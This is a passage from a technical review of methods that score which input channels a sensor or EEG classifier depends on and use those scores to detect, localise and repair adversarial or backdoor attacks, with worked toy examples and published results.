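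Suppose the predicted class leads by 2.0. Changes within the limit can cut this lead by at most 1.5 for channel 1 and at most 0.8 each for channels 2 and 3, and these cuts add up.

- Holding channel 1 fixed leaves possible cuts of 1.6, so {1} is sufficient.
- Holding channels 2 and 3 fixed leaves a possible cut of 1.5, so {2, 3} is sufficient too.
- Holding only channel 2, or only channel 3, leaves possible cuts of 2.3, which is enough to change the prediction.

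So {2, 3} is subset-minimal, but it is twice the size of {1}.

The standard algorithm starts with all the channels and tries to release them one at a time. It uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs, and releases a channel only if the verifier can show that the remaining set is still sufficient. The result is always a subset-minimal set, but which one depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the channels. In the example, releasing channel 1 first leads to {2, 3}, while releasing channels 2 and 3 first leads to {1}.

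For 64 channels, this takes 64 calls to the verifier. Each call solves an NP-hard problem, so in the worst case its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the smallest set in an ordinary network is far harder, because the number of calls can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Bassan and colleagues found a faster method for neural additive models, which run each input through its own small network and add up the results. They calculate how much changing each input could reduce the predicted class's lead, sort the inputs from smallest to largest effect, and use a binary search to find how many, starting with the smallest, can vary together without changing the prediction. After the sorting, 64 inputs need only six or seven checks. But few sensor models have this form, and one that scored each electrode separately and added up the scores couldn't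 use the timing between electrodes.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is unsafe to save time by checking each input separately and releasing every one that passes. Two inputs can each be irrelevant alone and still be critical together, which is the redundancy problem again. *FAME* instead bounds how much each input could favour each rival class, adds up the bounds for a whole group, and releases the group if no rival class could overtake the predicted one. This scales to larger networks, but the bounds overestimate the inputs' effect, so the resulting set may be bigger than necessary. The experiments are on images, and whether such proofs would be fast enough for long multichannel recordings is an open question.

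### Networks built to score their own channels

Some networks produce channel scores by design. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, began with the class activation map, a common way to explain convolutional networks. Many of these networks end by averaging each output of the last layer over time and taking a weighted sum of the averages for each class. If $A_m(t)$ is output $m$ at time $t$ and $w_m^k$ is its weight for class $k$, then

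$$\mathrm{CAM}_k(t) = \sum_m w_m^k A_m(t)$$

is the contribution of time $t$ to the score of class $k$. It has no entry for channels, because the first layer of the network has already mixed them together. Keeping the channels separate would fix that, but then the network can't compare them. When the classes differed only in whether two patterns occurred at the same time, a network with separate channels classified 50–55% of windows correctly, which is close to guessing between two classes.

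dCAM, short for dimension-wise class activation map, gets around this by shuffling the channels:

1. Put the $C$ channels in a random order and build an input with $C$ rows. Each row contains all the channels, shifted one place from the row before, so every channel occupies every position once.
2. Run the network, which reads each row as a unit, and compute an activation map with one curve per row.
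3. For each channel $c$ and position $p$, store the curve of the row in which $c$ was at position $p$.
4. Repeat with about 100 random orders and average the stored curves to get $\bar{M}(c,p,t)$.
5. Calculate how much the average varies between positions, and multiply by $\mu(t)$, the overall activation at that time:

$$\mathrm{dCAM}(c,t) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big[\bar{M}(c,p,t)\big] \cdot \mu(t).$$

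If a channel doesn't matter, its position makes no difference and the variance is small. The computation grows with the square of the number of channels, so 100 orders of 64 channels take roughly as much as 6,400 ordinary runs.

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on recordings with planted patterns. When the network had to compare channels, the average precision of one version was 0.43 with 20 channels and 0.05 with 40. The network's accuracy also fell, from 100% to 58%, so with 40 channels there was little to explain. In Serramazza and colleagues' tests on the same kind of network, dCAM reached 0.40, compared with 0.15 for deleting single values and 0.52 for deleting longer pieces. They also tested it on recordings of people doing an overhead press, where masking the values that dCAM ranked highest lowered the network's score barely more than masking random ones.

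Another design gives each channel a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the channel. In CAFO, Kim and Hahn's method for ranking sensors, the network turns each channel into an image of its repeating patterns and scans the image with three small filters. It combines the average and maximum of the filters' outputs into the gate $a_c$, then multiplies the image by $a_c$ before any further processing, so a gate near 0 almost removes the channel.

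The gates of different channels tended to overlap, which made them hard to rank, so Kim and Hahn added a penalty during training. They collect the average gates for each class in a matrix $\bar{A}$ with one column per channel, factor it as $\bar{A} = QR$, where $Q$ has perpendicular columns and $R$ is upper triangular, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} |R_{ij}|,$$

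where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The penalty pushes the columns towards being perpendicular, so that different channels have different patterns of gates across the classes.

Madiraju and Karimabadi (2020) presented an earlier network in *Instance Explainable Temporal Network For Multivariate Timeseries*. It gives each channel a separate gate for each class. They tested it on 15 channels of spacecraft data that physicists search for a type of magnetic event. On average, the network gave the most weight to the magnetic component in which those events are easiest to see.

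Gate values are computed with every prediction, so reading them takes no extra computation. But they show only how much of a channel gets through, and later layers may ignore a channel even when its gate is fully open. A defender would still have to delete the channel to find out whether the prediction relies on it. Gates and dCAM also have to be part of the network when it is trained, so neither can be added to a trained detector.

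### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. A standard approximation estimates how much one training step on a window $x'$ would lower the loss on another window $x$, by multiplying the two gradients with respect to the model's parameters. Wang, Xie and Chen (2024), in *Channel-wise Influence*, split this into contributions from pairs of channels:

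$$a_{ij} = \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x'_i; \theta)^\top \, \nabla_\theta L(x_j; \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L(x_j; \theta)$ is the loss on channel $j$. A later version, *Channel Matters* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the NeurIPS conference and calls the method ChInf.

If $x'$ and $x$ are the same window and $i = j$, the result is the channel's self-influence, $\eta \|\nabla_\theta L(x_i; \theta)\|^2$. It is large when the channel doesn't fit what the model has learned, so Wang and colleagues use the largest self-influence in a window to detect anomalies. Using this instead of the same network's prediction error raised the F1 score from 39.6 to 46.3 on spacecraft data, but only from 83.7 to 84.0 on data from a water-treatment plant. Computing self-influence takes one backward pass per channel, and gradients from the last layer alone are enough.

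ChInf is less suited to finding the channels behind a classification. It needs a separate loss for each channel. Models that forecast or reconstruct signals have these, but a seizure detector has a single loss for the whole window. Self-influence measures how poorly a channel fits the model. This is a weak guide to how much a prediction depends on the channel, because an ordinary channel can determine a diagnosis.

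### What to put in a deleted channel's place

Deletion and Shapley values both depend on what replaces a masked channel. Filling it with zeros can distort the score by making the input unusual, especially for a gauge that normally reads 150 degrees. Using the channel's mean avoids extreme values but produces a flat line, which is rare in real sensor signals.

Serramazza and colleagues encountered this problem when they used masking to compare attribution methods. An earlier evaluation framework, InterpretTime, replaced the highest-scoring values with random noise. As they replaced more of each recording this way, all four of their classifiers eventually predicted the same class for every recording, and the attribution methods looked about equally good. Replacing values with zeros or means distinguished the methods much better on that data.

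InterpretTime's developers avoided the problem by adding noise to the training data, which isn't an option for a finished model. On the overhead-press recordings, a different method came out best with each of three replacements. Serramazza and colleagues averaged over up to six kinds of replacement, and they describe the choice as an open problem.

A defender can instead reconstruct the channel from the others. This gives a realistic signal, but it requires training a second model and changes what the score means. Suppose a model uses only electrode 1 and ignores a neighbouring electrode with the same signal. Replacing electrode 1 with zeros wipes out the lead, which shows that the model depends on that electrode. Reconstructing electrode 1 from its neighbour leaves the lead unchanged, because the neighbour carries the same information.

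The reconstruction may be the more useful of the two for spotting attacks, because an unaltered redundant channel gets a low score, while an altered one won't match its reconstruction. But if the attacker has also altered the neighbouring channel, the reconstruction will include the attacker's changes.

The problem gets worse as more channels go missing. When a program estimates Shapley values by restoring channels in random order, on average half of the other channels are still missing when a given channel is restored, so much of what the model processes is unlike anything in its training data. Integrated gradients have a milder version of this problem, since the windows between an all-zero baseline and the real window are scaled-down copies of the real window.

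### Are the rankings right?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same recording, even when no attacker is manipulating them. Their channel rankings also change when developers retrain the model. Kim and Hahn trained each of four networks five times, on different parts of the data from 14 sensors in a smart shoe, and compared the channel rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For deletion, the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.15, so rankings from different training runs were almost unrelated. CAFO's correlations were higher, at 0.17 to 0.58, but still far from 1.

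Because the ranking can change when a model is retrained, a defender has to recompute the scores after every update. A changed ranking doesn't prove that the method is wrong. If several sensors carry similar information, each training run may produce a model that relies on different ones, and an accurate method would then rank them differently each time.

A common test of a ranking is to remove sensors and retrain. Kim and Hahn's network reached 94% accuracy with the three sensors that CAFO ranked highest and 71% with the three it ranked lowest, while earlier work reached 95% with all 14. Retraining measures how well a new model can do with the remaining sensors, but a defender needs to know which sensors the deployed model is using.

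Good accuracy after retraining can't show that a ranking found the right channels, because very different sets of channels can do about equally well. For recordings of the overhead press, Serramazza and colleagues used attribution scores to choose eight of the 50 body coordinates. Only three of them were among the eight that experts had chosen, yet ConvTran reached 83% accuracy with one set and 84% with the other.

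A more direct test is to disturb the channels thought to be important to the finished model and check whether this does more damage than disturbing others. Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, did this with two foundation models (large pretrained EEG networks that developers adapt to a task) and two smaller networks trained from scratch. The networks sorted five-second windows with 23 channels into six types of event. Wang, Yang and Coyle added random noise either to the channels over one region of the brain or to the same number of randomly chosen channels. The noise was either mild (half as strong as the signal) or strong (twice as strong). The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

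| Network | Region | Mild noise, region | Mild noise, random | Strong noise, region | Strong noise, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM (foundation model) | Frontal | −27.5 | −9.6 | −25.3 | −22.7 |
| NeuroGPT (foundation model) | Temporal | −1.8 | −0.7 | −19.3 | −18.7 |
| TS-SEFFNet | Frontal | −5.0 | −1.0 | −21.0 | −14.2 |
| MSCFormer | Temporal | −3.6 | −1.3 | −9.7 | −6.3 |

Mild noise on the frontal channels cut LaBraM's balanced accuracy by 27.5 points, from about 55%, while the same noise on random channels cut it by 9.6. Under strong noise, the two drops were almost equal, probably because such heavy noise makes the model treat the whole window as abnormal, whichever channels it is on. An unnatural replacement for a deleted channel could hide the difference between important and unimportant channels in the same way.

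The targeted region also differs between networks. If Wang, Yang and Coyle chose the region that had mattered most for each network in their earlier tests, we should expect some gap over random channels. They measured reliance on whole regions, averaged over a dataset, so the results don't show that any method can rank the channels of a single window correctly. A defender could adapt the test by adding mild noise to the top-ranked channels of each window and comparing the loss of margin with the loss from adding the same noise to randomly chosen channels.

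## Can dependence on a few channels reveal an attacked input?

The defender has to combine each window's channel scores into one number, then choose a threshold above which the window counts as suspicious. Choosing the threshold is the harder step, because clean predictions sometimes depend on a single channel too.

### Combining the scores

The combined number can measure concentration, which is the highest-scoring channel's share of the total:

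$$H(x) = \frac{\max_c |D_c|}{\sum_c |D_c|},$$

where $D_c$ is the lead that disappears when the defender deletes channel $c$. It can also measure inconsistency, or how far the prediction swings when one channel is missing:

$$R(x) = -\min_c g(x_{-c}).$$

$R$ is positive if deleting some channel changes the prediction, and its size is how far the new class scores above the old one after the deletion.

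Take the earlier toy classifier again, now with six channels. The correct answer is still A in every window.

| Window | Contributions of channels 1 to 6 | Sum | $H$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | +2.5 (A) | 0.41 | −1.3 |
| Attack on channel 4 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −3.0, 0.1, −0.2 | −0.7 (B) | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| Clean, one channel decides | 2.0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | +0.7 (A) | 0.61 | 1.3 |

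The attacker changes channel 4 from 0.2 to −3.0, which flips the prediction to B. Deleting that channel brings the sum back to +2.3. Deleting any other channel leaves it between −1.9 and −0.5, so the prediction stays at B. The defender looks for this dependence on a single channel.

In the last window, the model correctly relies on channel 1. But deleting that channel changes the sum to −1.3, so a rule that flags any window where one deletion flips the prediction would flag this one too. Concentration does even worse because the clean window has a higher $H$ than the attacked one, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the clean window.

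A threshold of 2.0 on $R$ would separate these two windows, but only because of the particular values in this example. When the attacker controls one channel of an additive model, $R$ equals the margin by which the other channels favour the right answer. It would be 2.3 whether the attacker pushed channel 4 to −3.0 or to −30. If the other five channels had favoured A by only 1.0, the attacked window would have had a lower $R$ than the clean one.

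To set the threshold, the defender computes the number for many clean windows and picks the value that the target share of them exceed. With 10,000 clean windows and a target of 1% false alarms, that is roughly the hundredth-highest value. The defender should set the threshold for the combined number and not for each channel separately, because if 18 independent channels each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 17% of clean windows would set off at least one.

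Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### A model that can work without some of its sensors

In *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) tested an alarm of this kind on input channels. They used the MHealth recordings of 12 activities and assumed that the attacker had compromised one of the three worn devices. The defender doesn't know which one, but does know which sensors share a device and would therefore be compromised together.

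An ordinary network may react badly to missing channels, so they built what they call a feature-removable model. It differs from the original network in its first and last layers. The first layer sets the removed inputs to zero and scales up the rest:

$$o_i = a\Big(\frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{selected}}} \sum_k w_{ki}\, x_k + b_i\Big),$$

where $x_k$ are the inputs, $w_{ki}$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $a$ is its activation function. If the nine channels of the ankle unit are missing, the factor is 23/14, or about 1.6, which keeps the layer's activity near its usual level.

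The last layer gives each activity a separate output between 0 and 1, so several can be high at once. Kurniawan and colleagues trained the model with randomly chosen inputs removed, and made it 20 times as costly to leave out the true activity as to include a false one. If $t_i$ is 1 for the true activity and 0 for the others, and $y_i$ is the output, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i w(t_i)\big[t_i \log y_i + (1 - t_i)\log(1 - y_i)\big], \quad w(1) = 20,\; w(0) = 1.$$

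If the person is doing activity $i$ with probability $p$ given the remaining sensors, the output that minimises the expected loss is $20p/(20p + 1 - p)$. Two activities with probability 0.5 each get about 0.95, and an activity with probability 0.1 still gets 0.69. In effect, the model gives a high output to every activity that is still plausible given the remaining sensors.

The alarm works as follows:

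1. Run the model with all the sensors and note each activity whose output exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.
2. Run it again without the sensors of one device.
3. If the output for a noted activity has changed by more than a second threshold $\beta$, flag every sensor on that device.
4. Repeat for the other devices. Any flag counts as an alarm.

With three devices, this takes four runs per window. It also reduces false alarms like the one in the toy example. Suppose someone is walking and only the ankle unit can distinguish walking from climbing stairs. Without that unit, an ordinary classifier's output for walking might drop from nearly 1 to 0.5, because its outputs must add up to 1, and that drop looks like an inconsistency. The feature-removable model should still give walking about 0.95, which would not trigger the alarm.

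A second network generated the attacks. It read only the compromised device's signals and learned to alter them so that the model would report a chosen activity. Kurniawan and colleagues trained both networks on eight people and tested them on two others. They counted only successful attacks. Most attempts through the ankle unit succeeded, while many through the chest unit failed.

With suitable thresholds, the alarm missed under 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of clean windows. It flagged 92% of the compromised sensors (recall 0.92), but 28% of the sensors it flagged were not compromised (precision 0.72). The recall figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by pairs of activities, where nearly every entry is 1.00 and none is below 0.79.

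Precision varied much more. It was 0.22 when the attacker used the chest unit to make the model classify lying down as bending the knees. The chest unit supplies five of the 23 channels, and 5/23 is 0.22, so the method may well have been flagging all three devices in that case. It still detected the attack, but couldn't locate its source. Kurniawan and colleagues accept this because they want the alarm to prompt someone to inspect the sensors, and missing an attacked device is worse than inspecting a device unnecessarily.

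These results are the most direct evidence that a deployed sensor model's dependence on a few channels can show where an attack is. They come from one dataset and two test subjects, and the attacker didn't try to fool the check. The method also requires modifying and retraining the network, so a hospital couldn't add it to a finished detector, though it could add plain deletion.

### When a clean prediction should depend on one device

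The long list of possible activities also lets some attacks go undetected. Suppose an attacker uses the ankle unit to make walking look like climbing stairs. Removing the ankle unit leaves the output for stairs high, because the data from the other sensors is also compatible with climbing stairs. The outputs with and without the ankle unit are consistent, so the alarm doesn't sound. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the sensors they missed to this.

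In a follow-up, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, measured how often such situations arise. Their criticality score for a group of sensors $g$ is the average output for activity $j$ when the true activity is $i$ and the model runs without $g$:

$$C_g(i,j) = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{d \in D_i} Y_j^{g}(d),$$

where $D_i$ is the set of windows of activity $i$ and $Y_j^{g}(d)$ is the output for $j$ on window $d$. A score near 1 means that the model can't rule out $j$ without that group. Most scores were close to zero, so any two of the three devices were usually enough. But the ankle unit scored 0.91 for walking mistaken for climbing stairs, and the wrist unit scored 0.97 for sitting mistaken for standing.

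The score depends on which activity is mistaken for which. The ankle unit's score was only 0.21 when climbing stairs was mistaken for walking. A defender could use a table of these scores before deployment to see where an alarm is likely to fail. Kurniawan and colleagues propose adding sensors until the important pairs of activities have low scores.

The criticality scores don't match the misses in the earlier experiment, though. Recall was lowest, at 0.79, when an attack through the wrist unit made standing look like sitting, but that pair's criticality is 0.05. When the attack made sitting look like standing, a pair with a criticality of 0.97, the detector found the wrist sensors every time. The two sets of results may come from different models, and criticality is averaged over clean windows, which may not represent the windows on which an attack succeeds. Criticality has not yet been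 shown to predict which attacks an alarm will miss.

### Earlier versions for images

Checking what a suspicious prediction depends on began earlier in image recognition, where an attacker can put a printed patch or sticker in front of the camera. Some methods do more than delete parts of the image, because predictions on clean images can also depend on one region.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is based on the idea that a patch designed to work on any image should still work when the defender moves it to another. SentiNet uses gradients to find the region that most supports the prediction and removes the parts that also support other likely classes. It then pastes what remains onto 100 clean images and counts how many predictions change to the suspect class.

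A large pasted region could cause errors just by covering part of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in a region of the same shape and records the model's confidence. A malicious region fools the model on many images, while the noise leaves its confidence high. SentiNet fits a boundary around the results for clean images and flags inputs that fall outside it.

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
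|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a face recogniser with tampered weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker on stop signs, for a model with poisoned training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Digital patch covering about a quarter of the image | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch beside a banana, filmed on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The transplant detects an attack only if the attacker's pattern also fools the model on other inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, tested SentiNet on images of faces with adversarial glasses, each pair made for a particular person. SentiNet flagged 0.7% of the images.

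Li and colleagues' own system, TaintRadar, deletes the critical region and measures how far the predicted label falls in the model's ranking of all labels. They found that plain deletion wasn't enough, because the critical region of a clean image often covers the main object. Their solution was to look at which other labels the region suppresses:

1. Find the critical region and fill it in, for example with random noise.
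2. Pick the $K$ labels whose scores rise most, since these are the ones the region was holding down.
3. For each of these labels, find the part of the original image that suppresses it.
4. Fill in only the area that these parts have in common, and measure how far the original label falls.

A patch has to suppress many labels at once from one small area, so the parts overlap there. In a clean image, the parts are scattered over features such as an ear or a tail, and step 4 removes very little.

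Li and colleagues set the thresholds on 200 clean images, aiming for 6% false alarms. The method detected well over 90% of patches in many settings, but only about 80% in several where they placed the patch at random. It detected 73% of the attacks that used adversarial glasses. They attribute this lower rate partly to the recogniser relying on a large area of the face even without an attack. The same difficulty would arise if an attacker altered a sensor that the model normally relies on heavily.

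Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, also use deletion, but of single pixels. They rank the pixels by integrated gradients, select those that support the prediction, and black out a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the label changes. The alarm's score is the share blacked out at that point. In the toy example, the ordinary clean window keeps its label until the fourth deletion, while the attacked window and the clean window in which one channel decides the label both lose theirs at the first.

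They report that clean images tend to keep their labels under this treatment while attacked images lose them. The contrast is sharper for patches, but it also appeared for attacks that can alter every pixel. If this also held for sensor channels, the method could detect attacks spread over the whole input. The argument that clean channels outweigh a corrupted one doesn't cover such attacks.

A less encouraging explanation is that some of these attacks look for the smallest change that works. They leave the image just past the point where the label changes, so deleting almost anything might change it back. A defender could check this by also deleting pixels or channels at random. If random deletions flip the prediction just as often, the alarm is detecting a small margin, which many clean windows also have, and not a dependence on particular inputs.

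### What carries over to sensors

Choosing which parts of an input to test is easier with sensor data than with images, because the defender knows the boundaries of every channel and device and doesn't have to guess where a patch begins and ends. The defender can often test every channel and device, which avoids the need for the gradient-based heatmaps that SentiNet and TaintRadar use. Those heatmaps would be hard to apply to networks that mix their channels in the first layer.

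TaintRadar's ranking is less useful for sensor models because they have fewer classes. Li and colleagues' image classifiers had 1,000 scene labels or 2,622 faces, so a label could drop hundreds of places. A seizure detector has two classes, so the predicted one can only drop from first to second. No area can suppress nine labels at once when there are only two, and with MHealth's 12 the test is not very selective. The margin is a better measure for such models.

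Transplants are easy with channels. The defender copies the suspect channel into clean windows from other recordings and counts how many the model then switches to the suspect class. This could expose a reusable pattern, such as the train of pulses that Meng and colleagues used as a backdoor. As with images, it would probably miss a change computed for a single window.

The test could also flag a clean channel as attacked. In the toy example, a clean window of class B could have the same contributions as the first window but with the signs reversed, adding up to −2.5. If the defender replaces its first channel, which contributes −1.2, with the clean channel that contributes +2.0 in the last window of the table, the sum becomes +0.7 and the prediction flips. Chou and colleagues could assume that small, harmless objects rarely overwhelm the rest of a picture. A single sensor channel can have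 far more influence than such an object, so a defender would need to know how often clean channels flip the predictions for other windows.

The pasted channel will also be out of sync with the others. Heartbeats on the pasted ECG lead won't line up with those on the other leads, and the mismatch may affect the model's prediction. The equivalent of SentiNet's noise test would be to paste in the same channel from a clean recording and count how often the prediction changes.

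### Detecting attacks that alter every channel

Signs other than channel scores can also reveal an attack. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chen and Wu, 2022) adapts three detectors from image recognition to EEG. They use what the network computes from the whole window, mostly in its last layer. One measures how much the output varies when the defender randomly switches off parts of the network. Another measures how the window's representation relates to its nearest neighbours, and the third measures how far that representation lies from the average of each class.

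Chen and Wu used recordings with 22 or 56 channels, and their attacks could alter every channel. Each result below is the range across networks and datasets for the best of the three detectors.

| Attack | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a very small change | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Attack computed on a substitute network | 0.57 to 0.87 |

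These detectors had to be trained on examples of attacks, and they didn't always work on other kinds of attack. When Chen and Wu trained them on the fast gradient sign method and tested them on Carlini–Wagner attacks, the detector based on random switching had an AUROC of 0.23 to 0.31 on one dataset, which means it usually ranked attacked windows as safer than clean ones.

So whole-window detectors can pick up some attacks that leave no single critical channel. But they can miss attacks that touch only a few channels, because data from the clean channels can obscure the evidence. To roughly estimate the size of this effect, suppose that 100 independent channels each have a normally distributed anomaly score, and the defender allows 1% false alarms. The alarm can use either the average score or the highest one.

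| Attack | Detected by the average | Detected by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one channel's score by 4 standard deviations | 3% | 61% |
| Raises every channel's score by 0.4 standard deviations | 95% | 4% |

Real channels are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect still has good reason to use both kinds of alarm. Their false alarms add up unless the defender raises each threshold.

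### Backdoors in forecasting models

Dilution of this kind appears to have defeated several detectors for forecasting models, which predict the future values of many channels from their recent past. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 existing defences against backdoors in such models. As with Meng and colleagues' pulses, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data. Here the trigger is placed in some of the channels and followed by false values, which the model learns to forecast when the trigger appears.

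Three of the defences act at inference time, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted them from classification to time series. The best, TeCo, had an average AUROC of 0.551 over three datasets and two attacks, which is barely better than guessing. The other two, STRIP and IBD-PSC, averaged 0.46 and 0.40. All three were also slow. The undefended models took about 2.5 seconds to make 200 forecasts, while models with TeCo took 25 to 38 seconds and those with STRIP took 198 to 278.

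Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between an attack that changes some of the channels and a defence that evaluates the whole window. But the attacks altered 30% of the channels, or about 107 of the 358 in the traffic data. An attack on one or two channels would probably be even more diluted across the window.

None of these detectors scored the channels separately, so their failure is little evidence against alarms that do, and if anything supports them. Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, TimeGuard, works during training and selects trusted data for each channel separately. They measured the distance between the model's forecasts and the attacker's chosen values, where a larger distance means a weaker backdoor. On the traffic data, with a fixed random trigger, TimeGuard increased this distance from 17.8 to 104.7. When they made it accept or reject whole windows instead,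 the distance was 16.1, no better than without the defence.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, go further and identify the altered channels before anyone trains a model. Their method, SafeTime, looks for the false values that follow the trigger rather than the trigger itself, which an attacker can disguise. To teach a model a false forecast, the attacker must repeat similar false values many times in the training data. If $\Delta$ is the change to the values that follow a trigger, a model trained to minimise squared error learns to shift its forecast after the trigger by the average of $\Delta$, so changes that cancel out create no backdoor.

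Ordinary data repeats itself too, since traffic rises every morning. SafeTime deals with this by comparing each channel with itself at the same time on other days:

1. Find moments when a channel, or a group of channels, moves in a way that is unusual for the time of day.
2. Measure how closely the shapes around these moments resemble each other.
3. Shift the moments by random whole numbers of days, 200 times over, and measure the resemblance again.
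4. Flag channels whose real resemblance is far above the shifted ones and also stands out from other channels. To test a member of a group, build the pattern from the other members only, so that a channel can't provide the evidence against itself.
5. Check most flags again after using unsuspected channels to predict, and subtract, each flagged channel's ordinary behaviour.

SafeTime then replaces the training targets of the flagged channels with estimates from the unflagged ones. Against an attack called BackTime, it flagged 99.8% of the altered channels, and 94.8% of the channels it flagged were altered. The trigger raised the attack's success rate by an average of 0.644 before this replacement and 0.013 after it.

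Most of SafeTime's success depends on the attacker altering several channels together. Across the two main attacks, it found 2,759 of 2,765 altered channels, but only 915 when Obioma and colleagues switched off the comparison between channels. A separate test is meant to catch attacks on one channel, but it missed some single-channel backdoors.

False flags were concentrated in the smallest dataset. On clean data, SafeTime flagged eight of 21 weather channels but only eight of the 1,156 channels in the other four datasets. When SafeTime did not compare each channel's score with those of the other channels, the number of false flags on clean data rose from 16 to 213.

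SafeTime examines a whole training series at once, so it can't raise an alarm about a single new window, but it does suggest a better way to set thresholds for such an alarm. A defender could compare a channel's score with its usual value at the same time of day or during the same activity, instead of using one threshold for all clean data. For example, if the ankle unit is always important when someone climbs stairs, a high score for that unit during stair climbing shouldn't trigger an alarm.

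### How many false alarms can people handle?

A monitor that makes one prediction every two seconds makes 43,200 a day. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean windows, staff get about 432 false alarms a day, or one every 200 seconds. A rate of 6%, the upper limit in Kurniawan and colleagues' result and Li and colleagues' target for images, would produce 2,592 false alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds.

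Attacks are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose an attacker alters 60 windows in a day (two minutes of signal) and the detector flags 54 of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 2,590 | 2% |
| 1% | about 431 | 11% |
| 0.1% | about 43 | 56% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 93% |

The table is generous, because a stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks. On a day without an attack, every alarm is false.

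Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. One false alarm a day is a rate of 0.0023%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a defender would need about 130,000 independent clean windows with no false alarms. Recording that many windows takes three days, but neighbouring windows resemble each other, so in practice collecting enough independent ones would take much longer.

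The false-alarm rate can also change with the setting. SentiNet's rose from 4.8% on a collection of photographs to 9.8% on a video of a banana, while TaintRadar's fell from 6.25% to 0.17% in a similar comparison. A threshold set on one hospital's patients might produce more or fewer false alarms at another hospital, so each site would need to check it on its own clean recordings.

Waiting for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm can reduce the number of false alarms. Chou and colleagues suggest a majority vote over ten video frames, which would have classified their whole clean video correctly and still caught the attack. If 1% of windows set off false alarms independently of one another, three in a row would occur about once every 23 days. But someone who climbs stairs for a minute produces 30 similar windows, and if one of them sets off a false alarm, the rest probably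 will too. Waiting also gives an attacker several seconds, which matters more for a wheelchair than for a fitness tracker.

A defender can also count alarms by device, since a compromised device may well stay compromised for some time. If 432 false alarms a day fell evenly on three devices, each would get about 144, with a typical variation of 12 if the alarms were independent. Another 54 alarms on the ankle unit would stand out clearly, although none would be convincing alone. The defender would have to allow for what the wearer did that day, because a long climb could produce the same excess.

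## Can the correct prediction be recovered when some channels are suspect?

Someone steering a wheelchair with a brain-computer interface can't wait for a technician to inspect the headset after an alarm, so the defender can try to recover the correct prediction from the channels that still seem reliable. Methods range from masking one channel, which comes with no guarantee, to voting schemes that provably withstand any change to a few channels.

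### Masking the suspect channel

The simplest repair is to mask the channel or device that set off the alarm and run the model again. In the six-channel toy classifier, masking channel 4 after the attack restores the correct prediction.

Masking a channel can do harm on a clean window. An alarm that uses $R$ with a threshold above zero goes off only when deleting some channel changes the prediction, so masking that channel after a false alarm always turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The monitor described earlier processes 43,200 windows a day, 60 of them attacked, and its detector flags 54 of the attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, masking corrects at most 54 predictions and spoils up to 431. These two limits are equal at a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, but on most days there is presumably no attack to correct. An attacker may also be able to cause a healthy channel to be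 masked.

Even when the alarm is right, discarding the suspect channels leaves the model with less information. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much accuracy EEG models lose when channels are missing. They adapted several foundation models and EEGNet to tasks ranging from imagined movement to seizure detection, using clean recordings. They then set each channel to zero with a probability of 50%. Averaged over eight datasets, balanced accuracy fell by 6.8 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest loss on any one dataset was 35.1 points. A defender would rarely mask half the channels, and masking one or two should usually reduce accuracy less.

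Much of the loss came from setting the channels to zero. Some of the models accept any number of channels, so Širca and colleagues could remove the channels instead. This reduced the average loss from 12.8 to 2.4 points for BrainOmni and from 11.9 to 4.8 points for NeuroRVQ. The remaining channels still held most of the information these models needed, but the models handled flat channels badly. Adding noise with twice the power of the signal to the electrodes most relevant to the task lowered BrainOmni's performance by only 2.0 points, while setting those electrodes to zero lowered it by 12.0.

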